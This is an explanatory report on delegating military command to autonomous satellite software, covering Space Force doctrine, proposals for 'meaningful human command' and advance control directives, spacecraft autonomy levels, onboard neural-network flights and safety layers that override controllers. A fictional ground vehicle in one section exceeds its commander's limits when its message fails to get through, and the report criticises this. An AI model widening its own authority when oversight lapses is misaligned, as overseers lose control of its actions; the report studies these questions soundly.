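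The memorandum uses the term "mission-type order" differently from the 2024 doctrine. It applies the term to all nine of its types of order and defines a mission-type order as an order to a lower unit that includes the whole mission of the higher headquarters. An order could therefore qualify even if it specified exactly what a crew must do. The memorandum cites other Space Force doctrine but does not list the 2024 publication among its references. It expires after a year, or earlier if a permanent publication replaces it, so the service may still resolve the difference.

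#### Permission that depends on a condition

An order can also include conditional authorities, the kind of permission that lets the head of Space Command decide when to produce the effects in an approved war plan. The U.S. Space Force doctrine extends this kind of permission to subordinate commanders, who may act once a trigger occurs. The trigger might be an event, a threat or the passage of time. Examples include loss of life, loss of a valuable asset, a unit becoming cut off, and a capability that will soon be useless if it isn't used.

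The Space Force puts these authorities into practice through pre-planned responses and pre-approved activities. The commander tells a unit to plan how it will respond to events such as a severe solar flare, a malware attack, a ballistic missile attack on troops or signs of hostile intent against a spacecraft. Having a plan lets the unit act faster.

For example, an order to a crew operating a communications satellite might allow the crew commander to move the satellite if another spacecraft comes within 50 km and the crew cannot reach the operations centre within ten minutes. This permission would be the conditional authority. The manoeuvre, with the burn already calculated and reviewed, would be the pre-planned response. The order might also limit propellant use and list satellites that the crew must not approach.

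Some conditions are easier to apply than others. Instruments can measure a solar flare, and tracking data can show that an object has come within 50 km. But hostile intent is a matter of judgement, and two experienced officers could disagree about the same approach. When a conditional authority depends on hostile intent, the crew still makes much of the decision, even though the response is already written.

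#### Who directs and who has to agree

The order also has to settle how closely the commander will direct the crew and whether the crew must consult anyone else. The U.S. Space Force has a pair of terms for each question:

| Arrangement | What the crew does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Follows directions from a designated control team that tracks the spacecraft | Continuous communication and recent tracking data or telemetry |
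| Procedural control | Follows orders and standard procedures issued beforehand | Rules that everyone has received and agreed |
| Permissive coordination | Takes a stated action without consulting anyone, provided that set conditions are met | Conditions that the crew can check |
| Restrictive coordination | Consults the required people before acting | A way to reach those people in time |

Positive control allows precise direction and frequent corrections, but it takes up sensors, communications and staff. Procedural control needs less of all three and leaves sensors free to watch the adversary. But it works only as well as its rules, and in Lombardo's Taiwan scenario, crews did harm by obeying an outdated one. Positive control and restrictive coordination both become difficult or impossible if an adversary cuts the communications links.

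The Space Force prefers permissive coordination because it lets lower-level commanders act on orders they already have. It accepts restrictive coordination as a safeguard, which might be needed when a satellite changes the tilt of its orbit, because the manoeuvre could cause a collision with other spacecraft or debris.

Crews also have to report. The doctrine allows for reports at fixed times, such as once a day, and reports after particular events, such as a manoeuvre or an engagement. These keep the commander informed without requiring the crew to wait for an answer. The 2026 memorandum sets separate deadlines for serious incidents. Units must report the most urgent by telephone or chat within 15 minutes of the incident, and some possible nuclear incidents within five. But a satellite in low orbit may be out of contact for much longer than 15 minutes, and the memorandum does not explain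 how the deadline would apply to an event the crew could not yet know about.

### Moving a satellite past four others

The U.S. Space Force illustrates these arrangements with the example of a military communications satellite that had to move to a new position, passing four other spacecraft on the way. The commander wanted the crew to fly safely, maintain communications as far as possible, avoid interfering with other spacecraft and limit the risks to the force and the mission. She included specific control procedures in her statement of intent.

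The route was under procedural control. The rules could define a "keep out zone" around other objects, and the crew could plan any flight path outside it. To do this, the crew needed a common picture of the spacecraft nearby. The Space Force does not say what would happen if the crew lost that picture, but the level of control was supposed to reflect how much the crew knew compared with the commander. If the commander still had good tracking data, she would presumably have directed the satellite more closely.

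Under permissive coordination, the satellite could transmit by radio between certain longitudes without further consultation. In regions where its signals might interfere with others, the commander could have imposed restrictive coordination, which would have required the crew to get approval before transmitting. On a single journey, a crew could thus be free to choose its route but need permission to transmit in some places.

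The example is a good explanation of the terms but an easy test of mission command. Most military communications satellites are geostationary, and they change position by drifting slowly along their orbit. If operators raise or lower such an orbit by a small distance Δa, the satellite drifts at roughly:

drift per day ≈ 361° × (3/2) × (Δa/a)

Here a is the radius of the orbit, about 42,164 km. Changing the radius by 78 km produces a drift of about one degree a day, or 736 km along the orbit. That is only about 31 km per hour relative to a satellite that stays in place. A crew whose satellite drifts at that rate would usually have hours or days to ask for approval before it reaches the next neighbour. The case for delegation is much stronger when an enemy spacecraft is manoeuvring nearby and the links are failing. The doctrine has no worked example of that situation.

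### An operator who knew the satellite

Another example involved time pressure. In the autumn of 2023, the 4th Space Operations Squadron was relocating a spacecraft for a task connected with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions. After a long move, the spacecraft began a last series of engine burns to stabilise it in its new position. According to the U.S. Space Force, the burns destabilised it instead.

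One Guardian on the crew had operated this type of spacecraft for eighteen months and recognised the problem immediately. The crew commander knew the spacecraft less well and trusted the specialist to coordinate the response with minimal oversight. The crew cancelled the next burns and carried out several short-notice momentum dumps. Many satellites turn by changing the speed of internal wheels, and a momentum dump slows wheels that are spinning too fast, usually by firing thrusters to absorb the excess momentum.

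The crew used its own judgement to fix the problem before the spacecraft could put itself into an emergency state, which would have interrupted its mission immediately and for a long time. The onboard protection could act without human approval, much like the safe modes that Morgan describes.

The crew commander kept authority throughout and chose to rely on someone who understood the problem better. That is a useful form of mission command, but it happened within one crew that was in contact with its satellite, so it is weak evidence about whether a crew should act without a distant headquarters during a fight.

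Another squadron's investigation of radio interference shows initiative at even lower risk. For several months, crews had filed routine reports about unexplained interference with a satellite. A crew commander and a mission expert compared the times of the interference with a record of their own contacts with the satellite. They found pairs of signals at similar intervals and suspected that another spacecraft was the cause, which the squadron's weapons officer confirmed. The investigation required curiosity and their leaders' trust, but no permission to move or attack anything.

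The Space Force chose these stories to teach mission command, and all of them end well. None describes a Guardian who misread the commander's intent, wasted fuel or alarmed another country, so the stories don't show how often initiative fails.

### The assumption that subordinates are people

In all these examples, one person delegates to another. The U.S. Space Force defines command as authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It expects subordinates to gain confidence, learn from history, report back and recommend changes to the commander's intent. The commander judges them partly by how they have used authority before. The Space Force did not write these principles with software in mind, and whether any of them could apply to it is a separate question.

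NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's main joint doctrine, also makes mission command one of its tenets. The UK Ministry of Defence's short summary, *Doctrine bitesize AJP 01*, explains that mission command relies on trust, mutual understanding and clear communication between leaders and their subordinates.

The Space Force already has a publication devoted to mission command, while allied doctrine for space is still developing. Britain covered space and air power in a single publication until 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence issued a separate one for space, *UK Space Power*. NATO's current *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) still combines the two, and it describes its space content as an overview of how space operations can support the joint force. A separate NATO publication on space operations is due in 2026, according to *AJP 3.29*, a notice from the NATO Space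 Centre of Excellence, which is leading the work.

### What four American documents say about software

The Space Force issued four documents between 2024 and 2026 that deal with command, and none of them assigns authority to software on board a satellite.

The 2024 doctrine delegates conditional authorities to "subordinate commanders" and describes pre-planned responses mainly as a way to prepare Guardians. An appendix mentions a growing number of services in which machines exchange data directly. These services are part of the network that helps commanders, subordinates and leaders exercise command.

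In its 2025 basic doctrine, the U.S. Space Force accepts that equipment can help with planning and make orders faster and clearer, but states that such systems "are not the C2 [command and control] mechanism themselves". It distinguishes command from battle management, which includes sorting targets, matching weapons to them and controlling fire. Battle management follows the directions of the proper authority but does not itself require command authority. Software could perhaps do much of this work without being called a commander, though the Space Force does not make that argument.

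*Space Warfighting*, the U.S. Space Force's 2025 framework for planners, comes closest to the subject. It calls war a human activity but notes that space warfare involves highly automated systems that "filter or reduce human decision making". The Space Force considers these systems necessary because of the speeds, distances and crowded orbits in space, and it calls for detailed analysis of how and when people interact with them. The framework does not provide that analysis or give the systems any authority. It ends by telling Guardians to understand the principles and break the rules when necessary, which few commanders would want a satellite to do.

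The 2026 memorandum defines commanders as "properly designated individuals" and does not mention onboard software. Because its rules are mandatory, this definition is the clearest statement of the four that command belongs to people. The memorandum does not specify what a commander may allow a machine to do.

Classified orders or instructions for particular satellites may go further than these four public documents. None of the four forbids onboard autonomy. A crew could presumably plan a response, get it approved and store it on the satellite as commands. If the satellite then checked the conditions and acted while out of contact, a person would have approved the response, but nobody would have judged whether it was time to act. The doctrine does not explain who would be exercising the conditional authority in that case.

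The gap matters most when communications fail, and the Space Force adopted mission command partly because they can. Delegation lets a crew act when it cannot reach headquarters, but the crew still needs a link to its satellite to control it.

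## Software in the subordinate's place: two proposals for commanding autonomous systems

When a crew loses its link to a satellite, only the onboard software can still act. It therefore matters whether commanders can delegate to software roughly as they delegate to people under mission command.

Two papers addressed this question for armed robots in May 2020. One was a monograph, *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). The other was *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), by the security analyst Robert Bunker. Bunker was doubtful because the theorists of mission command had only people in mind. According to a summary by AUSA, the US Army association that published his paper, he wrote that machines have no morals or emotions and do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

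Two later proposals are more hopeful. Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad, Austin Wyatt and Hussein Abbass would give a machine the commander's intent and let it choose the method. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, would have a commander sign a document beforehand setting out what the machine may do. Both proposals come from Australia, and neither discusses satellites.

### Why "meaningful human control" may be too narrow

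Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has been about keeping them under "meaningful human control". Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, say the phrase rests on two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and the second is that an operator's reflexive approval is not enough control.

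Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find four elements in most definitions of the term:

- The operator has the training and information to make good decisions.
- The operator can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening.
- Designers have tested the system enough to make it predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to disposal.

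They object mainly to the second element. A person who must always be able to intervene needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam or use to get into the system. Waiting for a person also loses the speed that was the reason for using the machine. Armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so a standard built around one operator's ability to override one machine fits badly with how they work.

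Their alternative, "meaningful human command", applies mission command to the machine. The commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine chooses the method. It may also divide its task and pass the parts to other machines. In a constellation, a lead satellite could assign work to its neighbours, and it would have to include the commander's limits in each assignment.

Hepworth and colleagues' proposal differs less from control than they suggest. It keeps the training, testing and accountability, and drops only the requirement that a person can always step in. Madison and colleagues report that some states and organisations already count limits programmed in advance as a form of meaningful control. The disagreement is over whether a decision made beforehand can replace the ability to intervene later.

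### A fallen tree and a lost message

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional battle. A wounded soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep aircraft away, so the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The first is fast but exposed, the second has some cover but may be blocked by debris, and the third is well hidden but slow, and steep enough to drain its power.

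The commander chooses the second route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the expected journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

The ground is dry, and the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so it only reports the change to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails to get through and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

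A good human driver would probably have taken the same detour, and Hepworth and colleagues present it as mission command working properly. But the order only required the vehicle to notify the commander and did not cover what to do if nobody answered. The vehicle handled that case by giving itself more freedom.

That rule is dangerous for a satellite because an opponent can often choose when the satellite loses its link, and so could also choose when its software may exceed the commander's limits. Approval afterwards is also less useful for a satellite than for a vehicle on a detour, which can turn back. The satellite cannot recover the propellant it has burned, and other governments may already have seen it move.

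### Which principles a machine can meet

Bunker rated how well a machine could meet the US Army's principles of mission command, which have almost the same names as the Space Force's seven. Hepworth and colleagues revised or confirmed six of his ratings and left competence out of the comparison.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander |
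| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | The machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies the goals and limits that guide the machine's choices |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can state a result without stating the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | The machine can solve problems nobody programmed it for |
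| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can calculate risks and compare them |
| Competence | Yes | Not compared | |

The higher ratings rest on a review of earlier research, recent advances in AI and the story of the evacuation. The story is weak support because Hepworth and colleagues invented the vehicle and decided that it would succeed. The story illustrates what disciplined initiative would look like in a machine, but it is not evidence that any machine has it. Nobody tested a real system against the table.

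The rating for risk acceptance looks too generous in both columns. Accepting a risk means being willing to answer for the result, which is different from calculating it. In the story, the commander accepts the risk after comparing the routes. Software could estimate the chance that a manoeuvre ends in a collision, but it would have much more trouble estimating the risk that an ally withdraws its support or another government takes the manoeuvre for an attack.

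Mutual trust is the only principle that both proposals rate as out of reach. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence in the machine may be enough, provided that it is reliable and people keep overseeing it. In human units, though, subordinates who trust their commander will admit a mistake or say that an order makes no sense. Engineers would have to build that behaviour into software as a reporting rule.

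### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, used the term before Hepworth and colleagues did, and meant something more cautious by it. Her concern is that a person supervising machines in real time may understand very little of what they are doing. Some machines act faster than a person can follow, others do so little for so long that the person stops paying attention, and a swarm may do too many things at once. Devitt proposes that people do the careful thinking earlier, when they have time for it, and record the result in an "advance control directive".

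The directive governs a machine during a stated period when people cannot intervene. The commander prepares it with lawyers, operational planners, engineers and specialists in simulation and decision-making. The commander who signs it must know the machine intimately. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points, and Devitt suggests they should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the machine.

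She leaves the exact contents of the directive to each country but suggests what it could include. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may perform and the law that applies. It would record the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and list who is responsible for which functions, separating what the manufacturer designed from what the commander authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine and the records needed for a later review.

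Devitt goes through the historian Martin van Creveld's list of command functions to show how this divides the work of command between the team and the machine. To assess a situation, for example, the team studies possible scenarios in advance, and the machine later compares its sensor data with them. To make a decision, the team sets the options and the conditions that trigger them, and the machine chooses accordingly, allowing for changes such as an unexpected loss of fuel. The machine also records what it does and sends the record when communications return.

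#### Testing at human speed

The commander learns what the machine will do by working with it in simulation. Devitt would slow the simulation down for a fast machine so that people can examine each decision, and speed it up for a slow one so that they do not get bored. Reviewing a satellite's three days out of contact might take an afternoon.

The simulation also has to include bad information. Devitt describes a military wargaming tool that delays messages, corrupts data and makes sensors inaccurate, to show how subordinates may carry out orders in ways the commander did not intend. The tool needed more development before anyone could formally validate it, so she offers it as an indication of what is possible. She thinks the first directive for a new weapon might be laborious, but armed forces could build up a library of directives and update it with new test data.

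#### How a signature creates responsibility

In Devitt's account, a person is morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, knew enough to foresee its consequences and were capable of making it. Legal responsibility requires an identifiable person who directs what the machine does and answers for its behaviour. The directive is supposed to provide evidence of both by showing who decided, what they knew and which actions they allowed.

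The same conditions can give commanders an excuse. Devitt accepts that a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible. After an accident, almost any commander could point to something the simulations had left out. A full record of the tests and the advice would make that defence harder to abuse and help show whether somebody had withheld information. The record would not settle how much a commander has to know before signing, and Devitt leaves the standard of training to each country.

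### How well the medical comparison holds

Devitt takes her model from advance care directives, which came into use in the 1970s. People use them to state which medical treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. As with commands to an autonomous system, someone decides without time pressure, another party acts later, and the consequences may include death.

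Devitt acknowledges that directives have a discouraging record in medicine. She reports that they have been of some use, for instance to patients with dementia, but cites a 2020 article by the physician Sean Morrison for the wealth of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover the possible combinations of illness and treatment. She warns anyone planning to use autonomous machines in war to take this seriously.

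She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited. Planners might find a small set of functions whose results they can accept, and the machine could not revise its instructions or go beyond the authorised actions. This is a good answer for narrow tasks. The examples she presents as less controversial include robots searching tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship, though many people would find the torpedoes controversial.

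Devitt also considers the objection that patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders mostly put others at risk. She replies that commanders risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not amount to consent from the people who might be harmed.

Two other differences matter more for satellites. Doctors and relatives who interpret a medical directive can see the patient and consider what the patient would have wanted, whereas a satellite out of contact has only its software to interpret its directive. Medical directives also developed mainly to refuse treatment, while a military directive has to permit actions as well. A refusal is easier to write in advance, because doing nothing usually requires less knowledge of the circumstances. This suggests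 that the forbidden actions will be the most dependable part of a satellite's directive.

### An invented directive for a satellite

The following example is invented. A 500 kg radar satellite at 550 km watches shipping in a strait for a naval force. Its commander expects jamming and signs this directive:

| Part | What it says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep telling the naval force where other ships are, and preserve the satellite for later use |
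| Trigger | Three scheduled contacts in a row fail, and the satellite's own receiver passes a self-test |
| Permitted actions | Choose which parts of the strait to image; send ship positions directly to the naval force; try backup antennas and relays; change speed by up to 0.5 metres per second in total to hold its orbit |
| Forbidden actions | Move more than 20 km from its planned position; approach another spacecraft; interfere with any signal or sensor; switch off its receiver; alter the directive |
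| Expiry | On a valid command from the control centre, or after 72 hours; the satellite then stops its mission, keeps itself safe and listens |
| Reporting | Record each choice with the data behind it, and send the record at the first contact, before accepting new tasks |

The trigger counts failed contacts rather than elapsed time because a satellite with one ground station is often out of reach for hours, so a time limit might activate the directive on a normal day. An opponent could still activate it by jamming three contacts. The commander should therefore permit only actions that would be acceptable even if an opponent chose when they began.

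The engine needs two limits. With an exhaust speed of 2.2 km per second, a change of 0.5 metres per second burns only about 0.11 kg of propellant, which sounds harmless. But if the satellite makes the change in one burn along its direction of travel, the size of its orbit changes by

Δa ≈ 2aΔv/v

Here a is the orbit's radius, 6,921 km, and v is the satellite's speed, about 7.6 km per second, so Δa is about 0.9 km. The satellite then moves ahead of or behind its planned position by roughly 3πΔa, or 8.6 km, on each orbit, and by nearly 390 km over the 45 orbits in 72 hours. A limit on fuel alone would allow that drift, but the 20 km limit forces the satellite to correct such a burn in less than four hours.

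Suppose the naval force leaves the strait on the second day, and the satellite's own images show it leaving. The satellite's purpose is to support the force, but it is allowed to image only the strait. Under Devitt's rule, it keeps photographing the strait after the force has gone. The ground vehicle in the evacuation story would probably have followed the ships. Following them might be what the commander wants, or the satellite's transmissions might show an opponent where the ships have gone.

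The commander could add a line allowing the satellite to follow the force into one neighbouring area, without transmitting there. That would fix this case, which simulation might well have revealed, but it would not help with the next case the team failed to imagine.

### Objections and replies

Hepworth and colleagues accept that software does not understand intent as a person does, but they think a working model of the mission is enough. They also admit that researchers have mostly measured how well people understand machines, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". It is hard to see how anyone could certify the shared understanding in their table until somebody defines it.

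Human subordinates, too, have to show that they have understood their orders. Madison and colleagues describe two kinds of meeting that the US Army uses for this. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain their detailed plan, its risks and the resources it needs. The ground vehicle also gives a back briefing, confirming the mission, the route and the main limits. This helps catch a wrong route, but software can repeat an order correctly and still apply it badly.

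Simulation offers a better check, because engineers can run software through ten thousand versions of tomorrow's battle, which a commander cannot do with a lieutenant. Software should also be compared with real crews, who misunderstand each other, sometimes fatally. Madison and colleagues give the example of the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and an American aircraft attacked Marines by mistake.

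Devitt largely avoids the problem of intent by requiring less of the machine. She writes that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while orders to machines will probably need to set out many more options and authorise particular paths through them. This makes the machine easier to check but removes much of the flexibility that makes mission command attractive.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomous weapons leave an accountability gap. They argue that people always make a series of decisions before a machine goes into action, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable through its existing rules and discipline. Devitt considers sharing responsibility among a team, but still wants to tie acts of war to specific people so that other countries can judge whether those acts were proportionate.

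Devitt has the stronger argument where force is involved. A chain of decisions may leave no one with much blame, especially if the engineers, the testers and the commander each relied on the others. The unit's rules are still necessary, because a single signatory cannot personally check the software.

Mark McCallum explains how such rules work in *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance* (2019), an article for The Forge, an Australian defence website. He argues that senior officers accept personal liability for events they had no direct part in because they trust the system that trains, checks and corrects their people. He proposes a model based on military aviation, where engineers certify the aircraft and operational staff regularly test the crews. Software that keeps learning in service resembles both, because it is equipment that never stops training. McCallum proposes that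 it requalify as pilots do. On that view, the invented directive should lapse whenever somebody changes the satellite's software.

The two proposals differ most in how they handle unforeseen cases. Hepworth and colleagues would have designers give a machine limits and preferences similar to those that shape a commander's choices, rather than try to predict everything it will do. The machine would combine basic actions to suit the circumstances, as the vehicle did at the fallen tree. They accept that complicated surroundings make misinterpretation more likely. In one of their examples, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data, and soldiers might mistake this for loyalty.

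In Devitt's proposal, the machine stays within its authorised actions whatever happens. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns. She holds commanders responsible for what a machine fails to do as well as for what it does, and asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. A commander who forbids every unlisted action is therefore responsible when the machine should have helped but did not.

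An autonomous system can handle surprises by calling a person. According to Devitt, the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, crosses the ocean by itself but passes to remote control when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A satellite cannot hand over control this way when its communications are jammed. Devitt's rule is safer for a satellite when a wrong action could start a conflict or damage another spacecraft, while the looser rule of Hepworth and colleagues makes sense for choices such as which area to photograph next.

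### Delegating and automating are different things

Delegating means letting a lower level decide, while automating means letting a machine carry out a task that a person used to do. Armed forces can do either without the other, and automation sometimes moves decisions to a higher level.

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observation, analysis and action in war generally, and fear that leaders will centralise the decision itself. They compare two divisions. In 1940 the German 7th Panzer Division had wide freedom in France, and its superiors lacked the technology to control it in detail. In 2003 the whole chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division advance through Iraq, so its commander had only as much freedom as higher headquarters chose to leave him.

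For satellites, the two questions combine like this:

| | People carry it out | Software carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters decides the response** | A crew transmits the manoeuvre that headquarters ordered | Every satellite in a constellation applies one rule that headquarters wrote |
| **The lower level decides the response** | A crew chooses a manoeuvre within the commander's intent | A crew writes the limits for its own satellite, and the software chooses within them |

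A constellation that applies one rule from headquarters is under very tight central control, even if no single action needs human approval. It may leave crews less discretion than the old system did. In 2023, crews could cancel a series of engine burns when a specialist saw that the burns were destabilising the spacecraft. A crew that can neither change the rule nor reach the satellite while the rule is running could not intervene in this way.

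Central control, mission command and autonomous operation are not three steps towards greater freedom. An armed force could go straight from central control by people to central control by software without letting crews make decisions. It could also practise mission command with satellites that do nothing on their own.

Devitt's directive fits either arrangement, depending on who may write and amend it. If the crew's own commander may, authority has moved down to someone who knows the satellite. If a distant headquarters writes it for every satellite and forbids changes, the crew has less say than the crews in Lombardo's scenarios, who could at least ask the operations centre for permission to depart from their orders.

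## What satellites have done without approval: tests and collision avoidance

Satellites in orbit already do some things without human approval, whereas Devitt's directives and Hepworth and colleagues' ground vehicle exist only on paper. In most publicly known cases, software keeps a satellite pointing in the right direction or out of the way of other objects.

### Six levels of spacecraft autonomy

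*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) offers a scale for comparing these cases, modelled on those used in the car and aircraft industries. Phillips works at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which sponsored the work and develops technology for the US Air Force and Space Force. Baker works for the defence company BlueHalo.

| Level | What the satellite's software may do | What the ground does |
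|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic controllability | Enter safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses the situation and commands everything else |
| 1. Ground systems assistance | Report on the satellite's condition and surroundings | Checks the report against other telemetry and commands the satellite |
| 2. Advanced assistance | Forecast faults and risks, and plan responses | Evaluates or changes the plan and starts any action |
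| 3. Partial automation | Act on its plans for faults and risks; propose plans for the mission | Monitors the satellite's actions and approves mission plans |
| 4. Full automation | Make mission plans, carry them out and report the results | Reviews decisions on a regular schedule |
| 5. Autonomous | Set the details of its own mission and carry it out, reporting on request | Checks occasionally |

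Apart from safe mode, level 3 is the first level at which software has authority to act. At level 2, the software may work out that a piece of debris will pass too close and plan a burn to avoid it, but an operator has to start the burn. At level 3, the satellite makes the burn without approval, but it still needs approval for its mission plans, such as a plan to photograph a different port.

Level 3 authority is broader than it sounds, because Baker and Phillips do not restrict the risks or the responses it covers. Responses could include moving away from debris or jamming a spacecraft that comes too close. They also count staying undetected as part of survival in military situations. A commander who authorised "level 3" without further instructions would leave open whether the satellite may use force to protect itself.

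Approval from the ground may come from software rather than a person. Baker and Phillips have a second six-level scale, which measures the share of operators' work that software does in control centres. A satellite at level 2 could send its plan to a computer on the ground that approves it with nobody watching. Both scales are therefore needed to tell whether a person decided anything.

Baker and Phillips want the scale to help explain satellites to lawmakers, officials and the public. They accept that some of its terms are undefined and that it gives "little help to designers or builders". They rate the spacecraft as a whole, but rating each function separately is more useful because functions can differ in autonomy.

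### Neural networks that point a satellite

AFRL (2026) announced in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a satellite in orbit. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or more numerical weights learned in training, rather than on rules an engineer writes. AFRL trained the network with reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulation, receives a score for the results and gradually adjusts to score higher.

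After further tests in simulation and in the laboratory, the team uploaded the network to a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions. Within a single orbit and without human intervention, the network turned the satellite towards its mission objective and avoided hazardous conditions. A low orbit takes about an hour and a half, but AFRL does not say how much of that time the network was in control, how large the pointing error was or what the hazardous conditions were. The announcement is good evidence that the network can point a satellite, but not of how accurately or reliably it does so.

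#### An earlier flight in Germany

This was not the first time AI had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, although the news site Infobae reported that it was. AFRL did not claim this in its own announcement. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier flight in which a neural network pointed InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, on 30 October 2025.

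Once a second, the Würzburg network took in 39 numbers, including the error in the satellite's orientation and how fast it was turning, and set how hard to drive the three internal reaction wheels that turn the satellite. While InnoCube was passing over their ground station, operators commanded it to turn about 149 degrees to a new orientation. The satellite came within one degree of that orientation on every axis after 114 seconds and held it for the remaining 276 seconds of the test.

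The real wheels behaved differently from the simulated ones. Some took up to about 20 seconds to respond after the operators switched them on, and the measured wheel speed sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The network worked despite both problems, although the team had not trained it to handle them. The measurements came only from gyroscopes, because InnoCube has no sensor that can accurately determine its orientation from the stars. They show that the network controlled the turn well, but are weaker evidence of exactly where the satellite ended up pointing.

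Djebko and colleagues describe their test as the first successful one of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. In an earlier attempt on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite, a network would have adjusted the ordinary controller's commands, but full control by AI got no further than simulation and ground tests. The US Naval Research Laboratory has used reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a robot that flies around inside the International Space Station, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Astrobee is not a satellite, so the Würzburg team's claim seems to hold. *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (SatNews, August 2026) reports that two American companies tested an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low orbit.

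#### How little authority changed hands

Neither the Würzburg network nor AFRL's appears to have received much authority. At Würzburg, people chose the orientation and the network worked out how to reach it. InnoCube's ordinary controller does the same job with a formula that engineers tuned by hand. In simplified form:

wheel command = −(k₁ × orientation error) − (k₂ × rate of turn)

Here k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. Nobody has ever approved each wheel command from this formula. Baker and Phillips make the same distinction, writing that autonomy determines what needs doing and control does it. On that view, the two flights tested a new method of control, which a satellite could use at level 0.

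The new method still matters to a commander because it is harder to check. An engineer can read the formula and predict what it will do, but can't predict what a neural network will do by reading its thousands of weights. Neural networks also tend to fail in conditions unlike those they trained in, so the Würzburg team varied the simulated satellite's mass distribution, orbit and other properties during training.

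### An agent that could choose but not act

In *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Whitney of the University of Florida and Melville of AFRL tested software on a decision closer to one that a crew would make. They trained an agent to keep a CubeSat working by choosing whether to drift, turn the solar panels towards the sun, or slow the reaction wheels before they reached their speed limit. Each training run simulated six months in orbit. The agent scored higher the longer the satellite lasted, and lost points for draining the battery or letting the wheels reach the limit.

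A copy of the trained agent then ran in an isolated part of the satellite's computer on LIME, an orbiting CubeSat. The agent received information compiled from the satellite's telemetry and predicted what to do, but it had no authority to command anything. The engineers could compare its predictions with what the satellite did.

Whitney and Melville recommend six phases for building trust in such software:

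1. Train and test it in a simulation of the satellite.
2. Explain its behaviour in terms that operators understand.
3. Test it on a copy of the satellite's hardware on the ground.
4. Test it on the satellite without giving it control.
5. Let it recommend actions, with a person approving each one.
6. Let it act by itself, within types of action that people have approved beforehand.

They demonstrated the first four and left the last two for later. For the second phase, they propose plotting which action the agent picks for many combinations of battery charge and wheel speed, so an operator can see whether it charges the battery when it should. This works well for two or three quantities, but no plot could cover every situation in which a satellite might meet another country's spacecraft.

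The sixth phase resembles the conditional authority in Space Force doctrine but is looser, because approving a type of action, such as charging the battery, does not by itself specify the conditions under which the software may take it. That is probably acceptable for charging, which rarely does harm. For an engine burn, the commander would need to specify those conditions as well.

### Safety layers that can overrule the software

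When engineers cannot fully predict how a controller will behave, they can put a simpler piece of software between it and the satellite, an approach called run-time assurance. This safety layer monitors the satellite's condition and the controller's commands, and overrides any command that would break a set limit. Its designers only have to make sure that it detects danger and has a safe response, which they can do without understanding the controller.

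The simplest kind of safeguard switches the controller off. InnoCube's version, which its team calls the Safety Cage, capped the wheels' speed and acceleration. A separate monitor compared telemetry with limits that operators had set. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the monitor disabled the controller and left the satellite idle until an operator reset it. The team feared that fast rotation would bend the antennas or interrupt contact with the ground.

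A gentler design changes the command just enough to keep the satellite safe. For a satellite with a maximum rate of turn ω_max, the layer could require that

dω/dt ≤ α(ω_max − ω)

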